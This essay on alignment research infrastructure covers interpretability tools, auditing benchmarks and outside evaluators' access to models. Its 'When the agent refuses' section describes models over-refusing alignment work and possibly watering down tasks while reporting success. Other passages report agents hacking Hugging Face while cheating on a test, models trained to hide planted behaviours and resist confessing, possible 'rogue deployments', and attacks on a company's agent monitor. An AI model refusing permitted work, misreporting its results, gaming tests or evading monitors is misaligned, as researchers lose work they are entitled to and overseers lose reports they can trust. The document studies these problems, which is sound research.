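Other researchers were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs did worse on average than simple classifiers across a large set of detection tasks. Simple methods could also match SAEs at spotting flaws in datasets, which had seemed to be one of the SAEs' strengths.

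Smith and colleagues decided to stop prioritizing basic research on SAEs, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. SAEs had still helped them notice, for instance, that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, though they thought they could have found this without SAEs if they had spent more time.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the detection test showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because the test measures whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on a few human concepts. He thought SAEs were more promising for removing an unwanted concept from a model's reasoning when nobody has labelled data that isolates the concept. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, the known technical flaws of SAEs, and a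 shortage of convincing successes. These seem reasonable grounds for one team to change its priorities, but Marks is right that the detection test alone would not have justified the change.

### Where the method stands in 2026

The evidence against SAEs has since become stronger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some of the weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned real concepts, these SAEs should score much worse than normal ones. They scored about as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well an AI could describe the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features while accounting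 for 71% of the variation in the data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On two of the measures, SAEs could score worse the longer they trained. When he compared four similar designs, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those just measured how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. On several others, the winner changed whenever he retrained the same designs from a different random start, so researchers had been choosing between designs partly based on noise.

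Researchers still use SAEs, and Chanin himself still calls them a core interpretability technique. In December 2025 the DeepMind team released a second collection, covering Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), and training more than a trillion parameters. The team repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized basic SAE research but hoped others would find the collection useful. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to trace how models carry out multi-step tasks. Outside researchers have since used the collection, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

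The best remaining reason to use SAEs is probably exploration. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes their clearest advantage as finding structure that nobody has labelled in advance. A linear probe is usually a better first choice for researchers who already know what to look for.

### Did the tools help or mislead?

One reading of this history is that people chose a weak method because the tools made it convenient. Arb Research estimated that 50–100 full-time staff were still doing this kind of work in the year to November 2025, most of which fell after DeepMind's announcement. People also tried to raise their SAEBench scores, and some of that effort went into improvements that may not have been real.

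Promising results from Anthropic and others in 2023 came before Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope, so these tools can't have started the excitement. They may have prolonged it, but nobody has measured by how much, and there is no comparison group like the one in the study of engineered mice.

The other reading is that shared tools helped the field discover the method's limits sooner. DeepMind published its negative results eight months after releasing Gemma Scope. Later critics also relied on shared resources. Chanin measured the noise in SAEBench by running it repeatedly on a Gemma Scope SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues used an open training library, an open model and two of SAEBench's own tests. Without good public SAEs, defenders of the method could have answered each negative result by saying that the critic had trained a bad SAE. Capsule networks ran poorly on the available chips and never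 got a comparably fair test.

This second interpretation seems closer to the truth, but the field could have learned the same lesson with less work. DeepMind's detection test needed a few thousand prompts, a linear probe and SAEs for one layer of one model, so somebody could have run it before anyone trained 400 SAEs. One failure wouldn't have been conclusive, and Lieberum and colleagues had a reason to cover every layer, since tracing a computation through a model requires it. Still, anyone developing tools for a neglected direction would do well to build one small tool and compare it with the best simple alternative on a useful task before building a full collection.

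SAEs were already popular when most of the tools arrived, so we can't tell from their history whether tools would rescue a direction that few people care about.

### A small direction that built its own tools

Developmental interpretability is a better comparison for that. It studies how structure forms inside a model during training, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Its central measurement is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change a model's parameters without making the model worse. Researchers can't calculate this exactly for a large network, so they sample parameters close to the trained ones and estimate:

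λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the nearby parameters − loss of the trained parameters)

Here n is the number of data points, and β is a constant that gets smaller as n grows. The sampling is hard to tune, and bad settings give meaningless answers. Timaeus, a small research organization that works on this direction, implemented the procedure in an open-source library called devinterp.

Timaeus and its collaborators have used these estimates to divide the training of small language models into stages, some of which coincide with the model learning a new skill. So a small group was able to build the tools it needed and get results with them. But the library seems to have attracted far fewer outsiders than SAEs did. The mathematics is probably a large part of the reason, because newcomers can use the software to do the sampling but still need the mathematics to interpret the result. The direction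 also has no equivalent of Neuronpedia, where someone can see something interesting within a minute. A similar library for the learning-theoretic agenda would probably do more to help the three people already working on it than to attract new ones.

### General tools for testing models

Some software isn't specific to one research direction. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 as a general framework for evaluating models. A researcher chooses the models and supplies the tasks and a scoring rule. Inspect sends the tasks to the models, runs any code the models write in an isolated environment, and keeps a record. ControlArena, one of the test environments for control, uses Inspect, so its developers could concentrate on the parts specific to control.

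In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an AI agent turns it into a long exchange with the model under test. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. Version 2.0 added 70 more. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has used the tool in its research.

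General tools like these could greatly help a neglected direction if the problem it studies shows up in conversation. Someone worried about a fault that nobody measures can describe 20 situations in plain English and have transcripts by the evening. But many people will use the tool's default situations, which reflect its developers' concerns. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator transcripts from Petri's default situations and asked it to work out what was wrong with a series of models. It succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% when it only chatted with the models. With the transcripts, it recognized models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but its successes at spotting a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the default situations mostly involve high-stakes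 opportunities for sabotage.

Established directions gain more from general software because they already have tasks and scoring rules to put into it. Debate researchers could use Inspect today if they had more good questions, but agent foundations researchers would get almost nothing from either tool.

### Models with planted flaws

The models in this test were themselves research infrastructure. To find out whether a method can detect hidden misbehaviour, researchers need models they know are misbehaving, so they deliberately train some.

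Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The behaviours include flattery and secret loyalty to a country. To teach a behaviour, the researchers trained the model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. The models then often confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver wouldn't do. The researchers therefore had an AI system extract confessions, rewrote the answers to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers, using one of two methods.

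This is a lot of work to repeat for every study, and earlier researchers had only a handful of such models. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the investigating agent, so the next group can test a new detection method without training anything. They used the models to compare 13 set-ups for the agent. The most successful gave the agent a second AI that generated varied openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

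The benefit of methods that look inside the model depended on which of the two ways was used to plant the behaviour. These methods raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. A group that had built only the document-trained models would have concluded that looking inside helps. Nobody knows which kind is more like a model that became deceptive by accident, so it is useful to have both.

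Deliberately flawed models may be one of the better things to build for directions that have not yet moved from theory to experiment. Finding a secret planted in a model is an easy version of ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because somebody knows the secret and can check whether a method found it. There is still no test for the hard version, in which the model has learned something that no person knows.

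### Who looks after them

Shared tools need maintenance because the models they work with keep changing. Until recently, TransformerLens had its own implementation of every type of model it supported. Adding each new type took a lot of work, so the library fell behind and requests for missing models piled up.

Bryce Meyer spent more than a year on a redesign that wraps the original model instead of rewriting it. Small donations funded the work. On Manifund in 2025, he asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for his mentee, Fabian, with a full target of $30,000 to keep the project going until the end of that year. Nanda, who paid for two months, wrote that he had often heard complaints about the problem. Meyer later had to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer he had worked with, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson released the new version in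 April and reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that it covers 9,000 models. Hundreds of projects had depended on Meyer being available, and then on his knowing someone who could replace him.

Updates also create problems for users. The new version no longer makes certain adjustments to a model's weights by default. Someone who moves an old experiment to the new version without noticing this change may get different activations and no error message.

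Trained models become outdated faster than software. A programmer can adapt a library to a new model, but an SAE fits only one layer of one model, so DeepMind had to train a new collection when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. AuditBench's flawed models are versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, and results from them will become less informative as newer models behave differently. Petri has a related problem because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic has responded with an add-on that uses the instructions and software from a model's real deployment.

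AI systems should reduce some of this work. Larson is working on a way for Claude to write the code that connects TransformerLens to a new type of model. This task suits an agent because an automatic check can compare the result with the original. *Building AI Research Fleets* recommends that research organizations keep thorough, current documentation so that AI tools have the context they need. Retraining a large set of SAEs would still take a lot of computing power, even if an AI system wrote the code.

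It is also easier to find new owners for popular tools. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it passed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). A library for debate or agent foundations would have few users and no company that depended on its upkeep. Anyone who pays for the first version should therefore budget for a maintainer, or choose something that stays useful without one, such as a plain-text dataset.

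## Access to models, compute and data

The student who searched Gemma 2 for a flattery latent could run her experiment because Google lets anyone download the model. She couldn't do the same with Claude or GPT-5.5, even with better software, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models on their own servers and most outsiders can do little more than send text and read the replies.

### What each level of access allows

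The table starts with the kinds of access that companies give most readily. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples the researcher chooses. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saved during training.

| Level of access | Research that needs it |
|---|---|
| Text output | Auditing a model through conversation, as Petri does |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how likely a model is to do something it almost never does |
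| Fine-tuning | Planting a hidden flaw in a model to see whether auditors find it |
| Internal activations | Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and most other interpretability |
| Full weights | Estimating the local learning coefficient, which means sampling parameters near the trained ones |
| Training checkpoints | Finding out when during training a skill or fault appeared |
| Training data | Tracing a behaviour back to the examples that taught it |

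The order is only rough, since a company may sell fine-tuning for a model while hiding its token probabilities.

Some small increases in access can make a large difference to what a researcher can measure. If a model answers a certain question with a secret password once in a million attempts, a researcher who sees only text would have to ask about three million times for a 95% chance of seeing the password once. If the company also reports the probability of each token in text she supplies, she can submit the question followed by the password and multiply the probabilities of the password's tokens, which gives her the password's probability from one request.

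Fine-tuning on a company's servers can be less useful than it sounds, because the company decides which training methods to offer. An outsider who can only upload example answers is in the same position as the restricted agents in the study of ten alignment failures. Those agents made much less progress on sycophancy than the unrestricted ones.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the first five levels. It can't withdraw the weights later, so other people can repeat an experiment years afterward, whereas companies retire their closed models. Most open-weight releases leave out the checkpoints and the training data, though a few smaller research models, such as EleutherAI's Pythia, include both.

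Open-weight models are a little behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, or 7 points. The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October 2026, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

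A four-month lag makes no difference to most of the research described so far. The agents that worked on sycophancy and deception, for example, mostly used small models far below the frontier. The lag matters for studying faults that appear first in the most capable systems. For that work, the index probably understates the lag, because it compares open models with closed models that companies have already released, not with those still in training. If automated research speeds up progress, a four-month lag will also mean a larger gap in ability.

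Outside researchers also depend on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scores 151.6, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 140.8. Western alignment researchers who want to study the internals of a strong model may therefore need a Chinese company to keep publishing its weights.

Hardware also limits access to large models. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a Northeastern University project funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers use NDIF's nnsight library on a laptop to specify which activations they want to read or change. The library sends these instructions to NDIF,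 which runs them on the model and returns the results. Because many people can use the same loaded copy, they don't each have to rent a whole machine for an experiment that takes a minute.

NDIF lets researchers study open models without having the hardware to run them. It can't provide the activations of a closed model, but a company could set up a similar service for its own models without releasing the weights.

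### Company programmes and the Alignment Project

Companies offer their closed models on better terms to people they choose. Chen and colleagues were able to test their agents on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because they did their study of ten alignment failures within the Anthropic Fellows Program. METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access and free tokens. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4.

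This access can produce findings that researchers probably couldn't get from public models alone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided more non-public information than outside evaluators had previously received. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but couldn't have made them very robust.

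The largest public programme, the Alignment Project, mostly offers money and computing. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and the total has since reached £27 million. The UK government says £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI. Researchers anywhere could apply for £50,000 to £1 million. At the launch, DIGIT reported that the funding included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which would be about £83,000 per project if divided evenly.

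The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could shape AI behaviour, and a Stanford team that wants to make training outcomes more predictable. Companies put little money into directions like these. The Institute also provides projects with an alignment expert, who may help an economist new to the subject more than the computing does.

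In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said the second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. The project's website later said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. Anyone who had planned a year's work around the second round would have had to find money elsewhere.

### Embedded evaluators

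An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company for weeks or months. The idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody testing a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and that safety depends on a company's procedures as well as its models.

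In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that in negotiating terms as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

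Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

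A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will apply interpretability methods, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

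OpenAI's terms for evaluators are tighter than those for an employee. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR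 got a narrower scope than it had proposed.

In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right, since most employees can talk to their colleagues without permission.

Even so, this access goes beyond anything in the table. Apollo plans to test four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. One is that training didn't reward such behaviour, which Apollo needs training data and checkpoints to check. Another is that models haven't attempted it during internal use, which Apollo can only check with records of what the models did for OpenAI's staff, and no open-weight release includes such records.

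Short visits can be productive too. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several.

The embedded programmes offer very little for neglected directions, though. They are meant to check a company's claims about its own models, and confidentiality makes it hard for the evaluators to share a dataset or a flawed model that others can use. None of OpenAI's four assessments covers debate or the theory of how structure forms during training. Researchers in those directions might benefit later if the contracts become a template.

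### When the agent refuses

Alignment research often looks like misuse. Researchers write jailbreaks, train models to lie, and plan sabotage to see whether a monitor catches it. An AI system trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to help with these tasks, whether a person or an agent asks.

It isn't clear how often models refuse alignment research tasks. Africa mentions internal evidence from the UK AI Security Institute that Claude "over-refuses on alignment research", but gives no numbers, and nobody seems to have published a refusal rate for this kind of work. Even a low rate could matter in a long experiment. If an agent has to complete 20 steps and has a 2% chance of refusing each one, about a third of runs will include at least one refusal.

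If an agent openly refuses a task, the researcher at least knows what went wrong. It would be worse if the agent did a milder task instead, such as writing weak jailbreaks, and then reported that the defence had held. Refusals would also push automated research towards repairing models and away from control and auditing, where somebody has to play the attacker. A company could solve much of this by giving approved researchers a version of its model with fewer restrictions, and an outside researcher could train an open-weight model to refuse less.

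Measuring the problem would be cheap. Somebody could give the leading models 200 routine tasks from published alignment papers and have people check which tasks the models refused or watered down.

### What a grant buys

Agents are cheap by the hour, but running many of them continuously is expensive. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, a hundred agents working around the clock would cost about $19 million a year. A company that owns the model and the chips presumably pays less than an outside customer.

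The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. If spent entirely on agents at $22 an hour, it would run three agents for a year and leave nothing to pay the people who check their work. The money would go further in theoretical directions, which need few GPUs. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour for an agent without a GPU, the same grant would run about 17 agents for a year, assuming the direction has enough useful work for them.

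Checking agents' work also costs money. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, six minutes of review adds $15 to each agent-hour. AI prices may keep falling, but the cost of review won't fall with them unless agents also need less checking.

Outside groups with good connections can partly avoid the problem. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about twice the Alignment Project's total, and also receives free tokens. Most small groups can't expect funding on that scale or free tokens.

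AI agents can partly make up for limited access. Mother Jones reports that METR and Redwood had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and that there was so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators wrote that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. With more days on site, people could have read more of the evidence themselves.

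### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck to useful automated alignment, which depends on building institutional capacity. It argues that AI developers are wrongly planning around a shortage of research capability. The paper disputes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment, which holds that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable the researchers are, so it will speed up as AI systems improve and keep pace with the risks from those systems. Some researchers and forecasters infer from this version that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

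Access agreements would presumably count as institutional capacity, and recent events fit the argument. A contract and a list of approved employees limit Apollo's access at OpenAI, and a more capable AI system wouldn't change either. OpenAI also took just over two months to sign agreements after Altman's promise, and a delay that long would use up between a sixth and a third of the critical period.

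But the claim that structural barriers are the main obstacle seems too strong for alignment research in general. Even the best model in the *TASTE* study was well short of human experts at judging research proposals, so better judgement would help too. A well-run institution with full access would still face the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. And researchers working on the learning-theoretic agenda can prove theorems without any company's permission. Structural barriers are still probably the main obstacle for outsiders who study frontier systems.

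### Should access come first?

If AI systems will soon be able to write software and collect data in a few hours, while contracts, security reviews and building trust still take months, it would make sense to arrange access now and leave the software for later.

This autumn, Anthropic began giving METR access about a month after promising it, which is less time than most people would need to build a good benchmark. But METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. So a contract may take a month, but good terms seem to require a working relationship, which AI labour can't do much to speed up.

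Employee-like access also depended on the companies being willing to grant it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just before release wasn't enough. The companies promised employee-like access 20 months later, after a serious incident and a lot of public pressure. Starting the paperwork in early 2025 would probably have achieved little. METR benefited from already being established and trusted when the companies changed their minds.

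Access agreements also expire. Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment as a sequence in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next, with humans delegating more each time. The sequence is only safe if the first generation isn't already scheming. An outside group checking every step would need access to each new model before release, and a four-month agreement might cover only one of them. A standard contract, a secure workplace and staff who have passed a security review would all remain useful after any particular model is replaced, so arranging them now is a better use of time than seeking access to the newest model.

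The argument for securing access first also depends on the research direction. Researchers who want to trace a frontier model's behaviour to its training data can't begin without a company's help, so they should ask for it early. Debate researchers can already buy most of the access they need but are short of good questions. Access hardly matters for agent foundations. Even where access matters, a pilot on an open-weight model is a sensible first step, because researchers learn which records they need and get a result to show the company.

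### Reasons for companies to refuse

Some of the companies' caution is reasonable, because nobody can recall published weights and a user can train away a model's safeguards. These risks are more serious the more a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Attackers also target outside organizations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If ten universities each held a copy of an unreleased model, an attacker would need to break into only the least secure one. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators and preventing anyone from working inside two companies at once. Because there are few qualified evaluators, the second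 measure would make it harder to compare companies.

Most alignment research doesn't need the riskiest kind of access. A service like NDIF, run by the company that owns the model, could let interpretability researchers read activations without releasing the weights. The company could log every request and limit how much data anyone takes out, since a competitor might use a very large number of outputs and activations to train an imitation. This would serve far more people than a programme that embeds six researchers at the company, but it wouldn't help anyone studying how the model changed during training.

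A company that hosts the research can also end it, and will be most tempted to when the findings could delay a valuable product. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can already withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

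The White House accord, in which the companies promised to work with outside evaluators, is voluntary. Until a law requires access, researchers should therefore assume that any of these arrangements could end at short notice. A group building tools for a neglected direction can protect itself by making sure every experiment also runs on an open-weight model, even if the results there are less interesting.

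## Deciding what to build now and what to leave

An AI system may be able to write software for a neglected direction next year at a fraction of what it would cost a person to write it this year. Some alignment researchers have argued since early 2025 that people should therefore put off projects that are mostly engineering, unless they have a clear reason to do them now. They can write down the plan, work on something else, and give the plan to an agent once agents can carry it out.

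Infrastructure can go out of date quickly. The usual comparison is with space travel, where a probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 will probably arrive after one that leaves in 2040, because engines will improve so much in the meantime. In a 2024 competition, some teams attacked language models with hidden instructions while others defended them, and the organizers published a dataset of the results. Those models are now obsolete, so the same work in 2026 would take less effort and be more relevant.

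The comparison with spacecraft only partly works. Suppose the engineering time that a project needs halves every year. A three-year project that starts now finishes in month 36. If the team waits a year, the project takes 18 months and finishes in month 30, six months earlier. But if the team waits a year to start a one-year project, it takes six months and finishes in month 18, six months later than if it had started immediately. At this rate of improvement, waiting brings the finish forward only for projects longer than about 17 months.

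Even this overstates the case for waiting, because a team that starts now can switch to better AI tools partway through, so a team that waited would rarely overtake it. Waiting mainly saves labour. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* describes a researcher who could either spend seven months on a large project, or finish ten small projects in six months and then do the large one in two more with better agents. The second plan delays the large project by a month and produces ten other results. It makes less sense if many later projects depend on the large one, as with the control environment ControlArena.

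### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some of the best recent evidence that software is getting cheaper comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

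Assuming an engineer costs $300,000 a year, Claude did the job for a little under a fifth of what engineers would have cost. This leaves out Sumner's own time, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version of Bun already seems to be running on a great many computers. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

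The agents had an unusually clear task. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions. This let Sumner reject code that broke something without reading all of it. Even so, 19 known faults got through. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

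Connecting an interpretability library to a new model is a similar job. Building a debate benchmark isn't, because no old version defines a good debate question.

### What stays expensive

Agents lower the cost of work that a test can check. Infrastructure that depends on people gets cheaper more slowly, if at all.

Expert judgement is the clearest example of something better agents won't speed up, because the researchers who rate proposals for a benchmark like *TASTE* won't read any faster. Access agreements depend on trust, which takes time to build. New ideas also spread slowly, so a benchmark meant to interest others in a new question has to be published early enough for them to read it, argue about it and start projects before agents do most of the research. And nobody will be able to record how people worked on a problem once agents have taken it over.

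Data also tends to stay useful longer than software. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that carefully chosen datasets are safer to invest in than software tuned to a particular model, because AI methods may change. Forethought is a research organization that studies how society could prepare for very capable AI.

Learning to use automated researchers also takes time. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt for a fairly optimistic case, in which AI systems triple the speed of research for one year and multiply it by ten for another. Those two years should give 11 extra years of progress, but Greenblatt expects to lose about half of that to delays in adopting the systems, the overhead of using them safely, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. A direction with prepared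 data and people who have practised working with agents should lose less.

People can often split a project into work that will get easier as agents improve and work that won't. For a debate benchmark, they could write the questions, decide what counts as a good judgement and recruit human judges now, then leave the software to agents. Sumner did a small version of this. Before any agent wrote code, he spent about three hours deciding how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, then tried the instructions on three of the 1,448 files. A team that postpones a project should still write a specification, or it may have nothing to give agents when they are ready.

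### A rule for deciding

The rule below is an illustration rather than a published method, and its numbers are invented. It says to build something now if:

v(T − b) + πΔpE(q − r) > c − (1 − π)c/s

The left side is the benefit of building now, which has two parts. The first is the item's value to human researchers, which is v per month. Automation arrives in T months and the item takes b months to build, so they can use it for T − b months. The second part is the item's effect on automated research. With probability π, the item would otherwise be missing when automation arrives. In that case, having it redirects a share Δp of the total automated effort E to the new direction, where each unit is worth q, compared with r for the work it replaces.

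The right side is the extra cost of building now. The item costs c today, but if nobody builds it now, there is still a 1 − π chance that somebody builds it later, when it is s times cheaper. The rule includes that later cost no matter who pays it.

Suppose one unit is a month of a researcher's work, and v = 0.5, T = 12, b = 4, Δp = 0.03, E = 1,000, q − r = 0.5 and c = 12. A software wrapper, which makes an existing program easier for agents to use, will probably get built anyway and will soon take little work to build, so let π = 0.1 and s = 6. Human researchers get 0.5 × 8 = 4 units of benefit from it. The effect on automated research adds 0.1 × 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 1.5, for a total of 5.5. Building it now takes 12 − 0.9 × 12/6 = 10.2 units of extra work, so the group should wait.

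| Item | Chance it would be missing (π) | Later saving (s) | Benefit | Extra cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrapper | 0.1 | 6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | Wait |
| Dataset of expert judgements | 0.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 9.0 | Build |
| Access agreement | 0.9 | 1 | 17.5 | 10.8 | Build |

Falling costs matter less than one might expect, because a lower price next year saves nothing if nobody builds the item then. If the access agreement also became six times cheaper, its extra cost would rise only from 10.8 to 11.8, and it would still be worth arranging now. Even though the wrapper gets so much cheaper, it would be worth building if there were more than about a 46% chance that it would otherwise be missing.

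The value of the direction matters much more. If the new work is worth less than the work it replaces, with q − r = −0.5, the benefit of the access agreement falls to −9.5. The agreement would then do harm even if it were free, because it would draw agents away from more valuable work.

The rule simplifies a lot by assuming that the group finishes before automation arrives, and that anything someone else builds later will be just as good and ready in time. It also assumes that automation happens on a single date, although Africa predicts that it will reach theory later than empirical work.

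### What nobody knows

A group can estimate its own costs and building time, and ask other researchers how much they would use the item. Bun gives some idea of how much cheaper software might get. The other inputs are mostly guesses.

Experts disagree about when automation will arrive and what current progress means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Companies have reported much more automation since then, but T is still uncertain, and it can change what is worth building. The wrapper becomes worth building if automation is 24 months away instead of 12, because its benefit rises to 11.5.

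Nobody has measured Δp, the share of automated effort that a piece of infrastructure redirects. The access agreement is worth arranging only if this share is above about 1.5%. An experiment that gave agents starter kits for randomly chosen directions would provide a first estimate, though companies may allocate their agents quite differently.

Guessing each input separately and multiplying the results is also a mistake. Suppose an outside group thinks its dataset would otherwise be missing because companies will keep nearly all automated researchers for their own projects. Then π is high, but the dataset could redirect little effort. Multiplying that π by the world's total automated effort would greatly overstate the dataset's value.

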